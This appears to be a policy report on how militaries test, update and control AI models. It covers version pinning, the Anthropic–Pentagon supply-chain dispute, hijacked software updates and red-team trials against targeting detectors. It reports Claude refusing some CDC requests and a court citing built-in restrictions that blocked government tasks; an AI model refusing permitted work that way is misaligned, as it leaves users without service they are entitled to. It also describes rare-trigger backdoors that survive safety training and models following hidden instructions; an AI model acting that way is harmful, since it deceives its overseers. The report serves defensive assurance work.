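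The strategy lists security approvals and performance testing together as possible "blockers", but a security review assesses only the risk to the network. When a supplier replaces a model's weights, the software that runs them may keep the same connections, permissions and known vulnerabilities. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the new version is as safe for the network as the old one and approve it, even if it answers thousands of questions differently or mistakes half of all tanks for buses.

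The two overlap somewhat. A new version might be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a document, and a reviewer can find this security risk only by testing the model's behaviour.

Kane and Chaudhry recommend provisional security approvals, with continuous monitoring, for models that change often. They would still require a separate, independent accuracy test for each new version. This seems right, because most of those 12 to 18 months produce no evidence about accuracy, and the accuracy test provides nearly all of what a targeting officer needs to know.

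The harm from the 30-day rule depends on how officials apply it. For most people who use GenAI.mil to draft emails or fill in travel forms, the newest model is probably the best choice, and a few new errors would do little harm. The rule doesn't explicitly require anyone to remove the old version. The department could offer a new model within 30 days and let targeting staff stay on the old one until the new one passed their tests. But the strategy's objection to models that are "months or years old" discourages this.

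The purchasing criterion may also give suppliers a reason to release updates quickly, but no matching reason to preserve the versions their customers have already tested. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the Pentagon to give more weight to how often suppliers update their products.

### Keeping the tested version or taking the new one

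Version pinning means keeping a tested version of a model until the user approves a replacement. The test results stay valid for the conditions they covered, but every known flaw also remains, and an opponent can keep studying the same model. Updating can fix those flaws, but the old test results are then for a model no longer in use.

The size of the known flaw matters a great deal in this choice. Suppose a detector misses launchers under a certain kind of net, and the enemy uses that net on a share $q$ of its launchers. If all misses do equal harm, a new version that fixes the flaw is better overall as long as the share of earlier detections it breaks is less than

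$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the enemy uses the net on a fifth of its launchers, the update could lose up to a quarter of the earlier detections and still be worth having. By the rule of three, the update would be justified if the new version repeated about a dozen earlier detections without a miss. If the enemy uses the net on only one launcher in a thousand, the new version would have to repeat about 3,000. The losses Sheng and Lu measured suggest that few updates would pass such a strict test, so the army should keep the old version unless the update brings other benefits.

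That could change quickly if the enemy learned about the flaw, perhaps from a supplier's public description of what it had fixed. The enemy would then put the net on as many launchers as it could.

Pinning also has to cover everything that affects the answers. An army that fixes the weights but lets the supplier edit the system prompt is in a similar position to the CrowdStrike customers who stayed a version behind. (It also needs the supplier's continued cooperation, since a supplier can withdraw an old version altogether.)

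Regression tests make the choice easier. The customer runs a fixed set of checked cases on the new version and looks for answers that have gone from right to wrong. The labels carry over, so an army that has established what was under 3,000 nets doesn't have to do it again. It could then test a new model in days, which would make even the 30-day rule workable. It should first run the old version twice on the same cases to see how often the answers change between runs.

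However, regression tests catch only the kinds of fault they were written to check for. CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases for its new type of rule, and all of them accepted any value in the field that later caused the crash. OpenAI had many tests, but none checked for flattery.

Keeping both versions running has not yet solved the problem either. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. In the three trials they reported, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points compared with using only the new model. They had chosen the warning signals after seeing the results.

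Staged release is the other common precaution, and CrowdStrike adopted it for its urgent files after the July 2024 outage. A new file now goes to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to accept it. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, the July file would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

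Unlike a crash, a wrong target can often go unnoticed. Suppose a new version of the model had handled a tenth of the Iran campaign's 340 targets a day and added three wrong targets for every hundred it handled, or about one a day. If the military discovered one in twenty of these errors, it would take about 20 days on average to discover the first, which is more than half of the campaign. Even then, a single case would not show that the update caused the error.

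It would be much better to run the new version in the background, with nobody acting on its answers, and have analysts examine the cases where it disagrees with the old one. If the two disagreed on 5% of targets, analysts would have 17 cases a day to examine. The comparison would miss errors that both versions make, but the update didn't cause those.

None of these methods deals fully with an opponent who looks for new weaknesses. Regression cases come from the past, and a background trial covers only what the enemy is doing during the trial. The enemy can start experimenting on the commercial version the day it is released publicly, which may be a month before soldiers get it. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want testers to attack each new version as well, for example with hidden instructions. Unlike rerunning the old cases, which takes almost no effort, this requires skilled people at every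 release.

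## Who controls the updates

Even skilled testers can check only the versions they receive. Commercial practice treats the channel that delivers those versions as trusted and always open, which is reasonable for a shop or a law firm. In a war, the supplier might use the channel against the customer's wishes, an enemy might take it over, or it might go down.

### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

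In March 2026, Anthropic brought two lawsuits against the Department of War, in which a central question became whether a supplier might turn its control against a military customer. Most of the agreed facts appear in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude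 wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and he then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

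The department's reasons come mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also its negotiator with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed its limits. He added that AI models are opaque, so a new version might contain changes the department couldn't detect.

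Two events had worried him. At a meeting in December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

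Anthropic also said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to its evidence in California, once it hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it can't see the department's questions, alter the model or shut it down. It can't patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The limits on use were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

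This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government didn't rebut it. On 17 March Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

A model can also refuse a task because it was trained to, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to enable the agency's use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave weight to the fact that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government tasks more than once.

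### Two laws and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Any of these, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
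| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also held that the government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public and denied it a proper chance to respond. She doubted that they feared sabotage, because Michael had written to Anthropic a day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

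In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

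Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use, because the law lists the word beside others such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the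 court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government separately appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Control without a kill switch

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". An army with its own copy of a model can refuse every new version, but its copy will fall behind what its opponents are using. The army will eventually want a replacement, and whoever trains that replacement has a lot of influence over what it will and won't do.

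How much power this gives the supplier depends on timing. Suppose the old version stays good enough for a time $u$ after the two sides fall out, and the army needs a time $s$ to approve and install a rival model. If $u$ is longer than $s$, the army loses money and effort but always has a usable model. Otherwise it has a gap of

$$s - u$$

If the old version stays good enough for nine months and a rival supplier needs a security approval that takes 12 to 18 months, there will be a gap of three to nine months without a good enough system. The Pentagon seems to have avoided such a gap when it moved Maven to other suppliers.

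The fear of hidden changes also has a stronger technical basis than it appeared to have in the California case. Judge Lin noted that the department tests each new version and had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a harmful change. But a backdoor with a rare trigger can escape ordinary tests and survive safety training, so a supplier that wanted to hide one probably could.

This is true of every supplier, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. It said the difference was trust. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Neither ruling identifies any tampering by Anthropic, and the government did not tell the California court that its audit of Anthropic's software had found any.

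An "all lawful uses" clause defines what the customer may do, but it doesn't remove the supplier's technical control. The government itself argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, a supplier that signs the clause could do this too.

### Starlink coverage in Ukraine

SpaceX controls Starlink more directly, because it runs the satellites and decides where the terminals work. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for a drone-boat attack. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying it was already off.

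A Reuters investigation in July 2025 described a more serious case. Its sources said that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost their connection and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had acknowledged a separate limit in February 2023, when she said it had acted to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

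This kind of control can also help the customer. In early 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to restrict service there to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian units using smuggled terminals.

SpaceX can change Starlink coverage in the middle of a battle. On the California evidence, Anthropic could not change Claude Gov mid-battle and could only influence the next version. A customer who uses a model running on the supplier's computers is in much the same position as a Starlink user, because the supplier can refuse a request or close the account at any moment. During an operation, therefore, where the model runs matters more than whether the supplier has promised not to interfere.

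### Hijacked updates

An enemy who takes over a trusted supplier's update channel can reach all the supplier's customers at once. In 2017 hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The security firm ESET found that the hackers had put a backdoor into at least three updates, the first on 14 April. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks and made computers unusable. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. NotPetya also hit companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

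The attackers waited 74 days between the first bad update and the attack, so a customer who delayed every update by a week to see whether others had trouble would have gained almost nothing. The backdoor also collected each organisation's official registration number, which the attackers could use to identify whose computers they had reached. An opponent with similar access to a targeting aid could interfere with one headquarters on one day and leave every other customer alone.

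AI systems are exposed to this too, because the software that runs a model usually depends on many free packages from outside developers. In December 2024, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images. The first bad releases came from the project's own automated publishing system, so checking their origin would not have exposed the attack. In March 2026, attackers put code that stole passwords and access keys into two releases of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program switch between models from different companies.

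Users noticed both attacks quickly, partly because the malicious code overloaded their computers. Code that stayed idle until a chosen day would have been much harder to notice. Neither attack changed the models' weights. An attacker who controls the software around a model can read the questions and change the answers, so a customer who checks only the weights can miss the attack.

### When the link is cut

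Hackers can also use a trusted channel to cut communications. Around the time Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers got into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working.

If a unit's model runs in a distant data centre, the unit loses it as soon as the link fails. A model on a computer in the unit's vehicle keeps working, but the unit can't report the model's mistakes or receive corrections while the link is down. Some software also stops when it can't confirm its licence online. A buyer can test for this cheaply by disconnecting the whole system for a few weeks during an exercise.

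A weak link may not be enough for an update either, especially if the supplier has to replace the whole model. A 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters would take about 31 hours to download at 10 megabits a second, and 13 days at one megabit a second. New standing instructions would arrive in seconds, so a unit with a poor connection can get small corrections much sooner than a retrained model.

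The Atlantic Council's August 2026 report on contested operations concerns forces with a poor connection or none. It bases its approach to fast feedback partly on John Deere and Tesla, whose tractors and cars mostly send their data over networks that aren't being jammed. A unit at the front may have to hold much of its feedback until someone can carry a disk to the rear, so it needs a model that is good enough to use in the meantime.

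Sometimes being offline protects a system. After NotPetya, Maersk used a surviving copy in Ghana to rebuild the system that controlled access to its network. A power cut had disconnected the server there before the malware could reach it.

### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with all of these threats.

| Remedy | If the supplier turns against the user | If an enemy hijacks the updates | If the link is cut | Main cost |
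|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on government hardware | Protects the current version but not the next | Fewer deliveries to check, though each is still a way in | Works if the hardware is near the user | Computers, staff and an ageing model |
| Open-weight models | Nobody can withdraw the copy, and the army can retrain it | Much the same as above | Much the same as above | More of the maintenance, and an opponent who has the same model |
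| Several suppliers | Works if a second model is ready | More ways in, but staff can compare answers | Little help | Separate tests for every supplier's versions |
| Contractual notice of changes | Works if the supplier keeps its word | An unannounced change becomes a warning sign | No help | Slower fixes |

Claude Gov already had much of the protection that comes from running a model on systems the supplier can't reach. This addressed the fear of a shutdown mid-operation, but the dispute then shifted to future versions of the model. The army also needs its own copy of the software that runs the model. If that software still downloads packages automatically, an attack like the one on LiteLLM could reach it. Hardware close to the front is also easier for the enemy to capture.

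An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives the army the most independence, because the army can train it further itself if the developer stops cooperating. The model is still shaped by its original training data, including any poisoned data, and the opponent can practise attacks on an identical copy. This last disadvantage may be moderate, since secrecy gave the network in RAND's experiment little protection.

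Adding suppliers makes a shutdown less likely but a break-in more likely. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing its model in a given year, and an independent 5% chance of letting in a hijacked update. With two suppliers, the chance of losing both models falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one delivers a hijacked update rises to almost 10%. The army can offset some of the added risk by giving both models the same cases and examining their disagreements. If both models depend on one shared package with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.25%. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies help protect it against a dispute with any one of them, provided a second model has already passed the tests for the task.

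Advance notice of changes is the cheapest remedy, and probably enough for a system that handles travel forms. A contract can require the supplier to announce each change, including changes to standing instructions and filters, early enough to allow testing. An enemy won't give notice, so an army that also monitors the model's outputs can treat any unannounced change as a possible break-in. To guard against an attack like NotPetya, the supplier also has to send the hash of each genuine update by a separate route, and compute it from a copy that the attackers couldn't have altered. The contract also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, though an attacker may try to exploit it.

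## Repairing faster than the opponent adapts

Suppliers send out urgent security fixes because commercial software has opponents too. Spammers, card thieves and malware writers watch the defences and adapt to them, yet email and card payments still work. If commercial practice can handle these opponents, perhaps it could also handle an army.

Commercial systems have a good record of coping with large amounts of hostile input. Wen (2024) wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware for over 2.5 billion users. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, though the total still came to €4.2 billion (EBA, 2025). In Britain, the finance industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and lost £703 million, according to its trade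 body, UK Finance (2026). The Gmail figure is Google's own, and much of what a filter blocks is probably crude mass mail, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter stops a careful attacker writing to one person.

### What happens to a detector that nobody updates

They cope by repairing their models quickly, not because the models are hard to fool. Malware research shows how quickly a detector can decay without updates. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested a well-known detector of malicious Android apps using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. The detector scored 0.91 when they mixed apps from three years and split them at random into training and test sets, which let it train on close relatives of the malware in the test. Its average fell to 0.58 when they trained it on apps from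 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, as it would be used in practice.

They then retrained the detector every month, after labelling the new apps it was least sure about.

| New apps labelled over two years | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 |

Labelling a quarter of the apps was as good as labelling all of them, and took about 25 labels a day. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check 80 apps a day. But the real stream of apps is larger than their sample. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play, so labelling even 1% of them would take 100 labels a day.

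Longer studies found more decay. In a longer version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed the same kind of detector for four years without updates. Its score fell from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013. The better ones scored about 0.9 on apps from 2014, about 0.4 on those from 2016 and 2017, and about 0.3 on those from 2018 to 2025. Monthly retraining on 400 chosen apps raised the last two scores to 0.87 and 0.71. Another retraining method with the same number of labels reached only 0.52 and 0.21, so how much feedback helps depends on how it is used.

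Opponents caused only part of this decay. In the McNdroid data, harmless apps changed more than malicious ones. *TIF* (2025) separates the natural drift of malware from attacks by someone who has studied the detector, and leaves the attacks for later work. Kan and colleagues found much less decay for Windows programs and PDF files, although their PDF test lasted only ten weeks. The Android figures are good evidence that frequent retraining can keep an ageing detector useful, but an opponent who targets a specific detector could do more damage than those figures show.

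### How fraud teams keep up

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes such an opponent at Amazon. Fraudsters probe Amazon's checks, then place orders just below the level of suspicion that would trigger an investigation. Amazon's software therefore gives extra weight to new cases near that level. It trains in minutes, and Amazon can apply the result to every later order.

JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, uses a language model to analyse suspicious cases for its fraud experts. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *SHERLOCK* that staff can add a description of a new trick to the material the model consults, with almost immediate effect. If the share of the model's conclusions that experts accept falls by 5%, the system starts retraining the model on their corrections. This happened twice in 90 days, and after retraining the share recovered over about a week. The model may have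 improved faster than this suggests, because the company tracks a seven-day average, which would take a week to recover fully even if the model improved overnight. The share also doesn't measure how much fraud is caught.

A fraud team can tolerate mistakes while it waits for the fix. Amazon's rule for accepting an order shows this well. Let $v$ be the price, $m$ the profit margin, $c$ the cost of an investigation and $f$ the cost of annoying an honest customer. In the simplest version of the rule, Amazon should accept the order if the probability of fraud is below

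$$\frac{vm + c + f}{v + f}$$

With a $500 order, a 10% margin and illustrative costs of $5 and $20, the limit is about 14%. The company would knowingly accept an order with a one-in-eight chance of fraud because it can make up the loss on other orders. The losses in Britain are also small, averaging about £185 a case in 2025, and banks refunded almost all victims of unauthorised fraud.

Fraudsters learn slowly. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that a thief has a limited number of stolen cards, gets delayed and uncertain feedback from each attempt, and loses cards to automatic blocking. An opponent who practises on the public version of a military model faces none of these limits.

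Commercial defences do much worse when criminals get round these advantages. British losses from scams that persuade people to make a payment rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. The real customer makes the payment, so checking the payer's identity won't catch the scam. The average case cost about £2,300, and banks refunded 61% of the losses. In Europe, customers bore about 85% of the fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams.

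### Why the three assumptions need one another

So far this report has tested each commercial assumption separately, but fraud defence works because the assumptions support one another. A bank doesn't need benign data if it notices its failures and can afford the losses. It can afford them partly because it stops each trick quickly, which requires noticing the failures and being able to change the software everywhere at once.

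Suppose a system makes $n$ decisions a day, a new trick spoils an extra share $p$ of them, each spoiled decision does harm $h$, and the repair cycle takes $R$ days. The trick then does total harm of

$$n \times p \times h \times R$$

A trick that spoiled 1% of the Iran campaign's 340 targets a day would cause about 24 wrong targets if the military repaired the system in a week, and about 129 if the repair took longer than the 38-day campaign. Faster repair reduces the number of wrong strikes, but not the harm each one causes.

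The repair cycle starts when the first failure occurs, even if nobody reports it until later. If nobody notices the failure, $R$ has no upper limit, however fast the programmers are. Even fraud teams have this problem. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes labels supplied by investigators from labels based on customers' complaints, which often arrive much later. After someone notices, the old model still makes predictions until the new one is running, as *When to Retrain* (2026) observes.

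Fast retraining also depends on accurate feedback. If an opponent can leave convincing wreckage at a decoy site, analysts may label the strike a success, and the next model will learn to classify decoys as real targets with more confidence. A fraudster can't easily corrupt a bank's feedback this way, because the real cardholder will dispute the charge.

### The repair cycle as a share of the opponent's

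If the opponent finds a new countermeasure every $A$ days and each repair takes $R$ days, the system is degraded for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{R}{A}$$

Once $R$ reaches $A$, it is degraded all the time. The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Case | Days between countermeasures ($A$) | Days to repair ($R$) | Share of time degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 14 | 1 | 7% |
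| Drone unit with its own programmers | 42 | 7 | 17% |
| Model that needs central approval | 42 | 60 | Always |

Each fix to the centrally approved model arrives 18 days after the opponent has switched to the next countermeasure. If the Pentagon took the full 30 days its strategy allows for deploying a new model, and did everything else instantly, the model would still be degraded 71% of the time.

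Late fixes still help, because without them the number of unrepaired countermeasures would keep growing. With them, when $R$ is larger than $A$, that number averages $R/A$, which is about 1.4 in the last case.

The finding that the approved model is always degraded also depends on the opponent keeping to a regular schedule. If countermeasures arrive at random, still 42 days apart on average, the share of time spent degraded is $1 - e^{-R/A}$, which is 76% for the approved model and 15% for the drone unit. If the opponent starts looking for a new countermeasure only after the old one stops working, and then needs 42 days to find it, the approved model is degraded for 60 days out of every 102, or 59% of the time. The order of the three cases stays the same under all these assumptions.

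The model treats a system as either degraded or repaired, whereas real repairs are often gradual and partial. For example, Russia's jet-powered attack drones threaten the cheaper layer of Ukraine's air defence, which keeps the whole system affordable, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. At the start of summer 2026, Ukraine was intercepting 50–60% of them. A few months later, its General Staff reported 77.4%, a figure quoted by Muchitsch (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. The share getting through had roughly halved, from 40–50% to about 23%, but the new drones still made a difference. The General Staff was also reporting on its own side's performance, and much of the improvement may have come from new interceptors and practice, not software.

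### Countermeasures saved for the decisive day

A more serious omission is the opponent's ability to choose when to use a countermeasure. In 1942 British scientists knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. Commanders held the strips back for more than a year, largely because they feared that Germany would copy the idea. Bombers first dropped them over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and the British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, about 1.5%, at a time when losses of 4 or 5% were common. German forces adapted with new tactics and radars, but too late to protect Hamburg.

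The share $R/A$ can be very misleading when the opponent has saved a countermeasure. If programmers repair a system in a day and $A$ is 42 days, the system is degraded only 2% of the time. But if the opponent needs it to fail for one night, a one-day repair comes too late. Fast repair may even encourage saving, because an opponent whose countermeasure will work only briefly after its first use has more reason to wait for a day when a brief failure matters.

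Fraudsters have much less reason to wait. No single day decides whether they succeed, and one bad day won't destroy the bank, although scammers do concentrate on the holiday season and Wen describes a second wave as they adjust to Gmail's defences. A thief who holds back a trick also risks another thief using it first and alerting the bank.

Armies that save a countermeasure for later also risk it going stale. If each monthly update had a 10% chance of breaking it by accident, it would have about a 53% chance of still working after six months. This is an advantage of frequent updates, but the opponent may be able to test the countermeasure on the public version of the model and replace it if it stops working. An army therefore also needs to know how badly it would do on the first day an opponent uses a countermeasure it has never seen, which a record of fast repairs cannot show.

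### Which military uses resemble fraud detection

The comparison with fraud detection holds for some military uses and fails for others.

| Use | When people learn of a failure | Harm from one day of failure | Like fraud detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise office work | Usually within days | Wasted work, sometimes a leak | Yes |
| Cyber defence | Minutes to months | From one infected computer to a disabled network | On most days |
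| Drone guidance | Often within minutes | Usually some lost drones | Yes, if the unit can make its own repairs |
| Missile defence | Usually at once | Many deaths | Only in part |
| Target nomination | Often late or never | Wrongful deaths, targets missed | No |

Office work is the easiest case because most of the input comes from colleagues. An assistant that reads outside email faces opponents, much as a spam filter does, but limiting what it can send or delete keeps most failures small.

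Cyber defence is the closest match, since malware detection is already one of the commercial fields that cope with an adversary. Constant change alone doesn't defeat commercial filters. Google (2020) reported that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next. But a state can hold a way into a network in reserve until a war starts. The attackers behind NotPetya waited 74 days before launching their attack. Military networks can rely on commercial updates for everyday threats, but they also need backups and a way to keep working if their defences fail.

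In drone guidance, people see many failures and each usually causes little loss, so the comparison depends mostly on where the programmers are. A unit that can change its own software may repair it in a week. If the unit has to send recordings to a distant supplier and wait for an approved version, the same drone belongs nearer the last row of the repair table. Jamming could add to the delay, and Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The comparison covers only drones whose targets a person has already chosen.

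Missile defence is harder to classify. Crews normally know when a missile gets through, and a country under attack every night gets plenty of feedback, which helps explain how Ukraine could improve within months. A country at peace gets almost none, so its opponent can save new decoys for the opening attack. Even in a long war, people die while defenders learn. Fast repair is therefore very valuable, but it can't justify fielding a system whose first failure might be a missile hitting a city, unless the alternative is no defence at all.

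Target nomination is the least like fraud detection. If the system nominates one wrong target a day and one error in twenty is discovered, the first discovery again takes about 20 days. If the opponent introduces a new countermeasure every 42 days, the system would be degraded nearly half the time, even if the supplier could write, test and deliver each fix instantly. To discover errors sooner, the military would have to examine more of its strikes, or test the system against deliberate deception before anyone acts on its answers.

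## Practices that do not rely on the three assumptions

A test against deliberate deception needs a written statement of what the deceiver can do. Without one, the testers will argue afterwards about whether a trick was fair, and a buyer won't know what a clean result covers. An assurance claim for a contested environment should therefore describe what the opponent can do, as well as the weather and the camera.

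### A claim that includes the opponent

Suppose an army wants a model that searches drone photographs for missile launchers. The model nominates vehicles to an analyst, who decides which ones to pass on as possible targets. With illustrative numbers, the claim might be:

> Version 4 and a trained analyst together report fewer than 1% of large civilian vehicles as launchers and find at least 80% of the launchers in view, while an opponent with the stated means tries to deceive them.

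The claim must include both thresholds because a model could avoid endangering a bus by nominating nothing. It covers the analyst because strikes are based on what the analyst passes on.

The operating conditions are daylight without snow, one type of camera looking down at 30 to 60 degrees, farmland and small towns in one region, and at most 30 nominations an hour for each analyst, which allows about two minutes per vehicle.

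The threat model describes an opponent who wants to hide launchers, or to discredit the army by getting it to strike civilian vehicles. The opponent has no copy of the model the army uses but can practise on commercial ones. It can use paint, nets and decoys, and choose where vehicles go. It has three months and a budget equal to the price of a few launchers. It can't alter the army's model, its training data or its updates, and the army needs separate evidence for each of these claims.

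| Part of the argument | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of model and analyst together | Tests on known vehicles, with analysts working at normal speed | A repeatable way to get civilian vehicles passed on, or to hide launchers in view |
| Operating conditions | Tests across the terrain, light and angles listed | Snow, a new camera, or a staff cut that doubles each analyst's load |
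| What the opponent can do | Trials against an opposing team | Signs of a method or budget outside the threat model |
| What the opponent can't touch | Records of data origin, weights on army computers, checked updates | A captured sensor, a leaked copy of the model or a break-in at the supplier |
| Version 4 | Hashes of the weights, standing instructions and serving software | Any change the army has not tested |

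Forwarding none of 300 known civilian vehicles would support the 1% figure with 95% confidence, and finding 88 of 100 known launchers would support the 80% figure. Both results would hold only for the mix of scenes and the deceptions in the test.

Ordinary design and code reviews still help with the parts of the system outside the neural network, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Software Systems* (2025) warns that they may give little evidence about the network itself.

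### Trials against an opposing team

In a free-play trial, an opposing team picks its own methods within the threat model, sees what happened and tries again, whereas in a scripted test the testers choose the nets and decoys in advance. In a DARPA trial, Marines beat the detector this way in a single day.

A trial in which the opposing team fails is harder to interpret. Suppose each new trick has an independent 1% chance of working. A team that tries 50 tricks has a 61% chance of finding nothing, but an opponent who tries 500 has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The army should therefore report the team's effort along with the result, for example that ten skilled people found no repeatable trick in two weeks, since an opponent with three months may still find one.

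Organisers can also spoil a trial by restricting the opposing team. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large US war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, and sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and limited what he could do next, because thousands of troops still had other things to practise. As a result, the rest of the game gave little evidence of how the American force would do against an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

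DARPA's main research programme on protecting AI from deception, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ran from about 2020 to 2024 and sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack. Its most useful products were arguably tools for testing, including Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and more than 1,000 photographs of adversarial patches in public places. In *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg and colleagues used these photographs to test three detectors. Changes in distance, angle and light made the patches unreliable, but some still caused the intended false detections, occasionally on a detector they had not been designed for.

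DARPA began handing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. GARD has not produced a publicly known defence that holds against every new attack. While GARD was running, the National Academies found that existing defences targeted known attacks and were ineffective against new ones.

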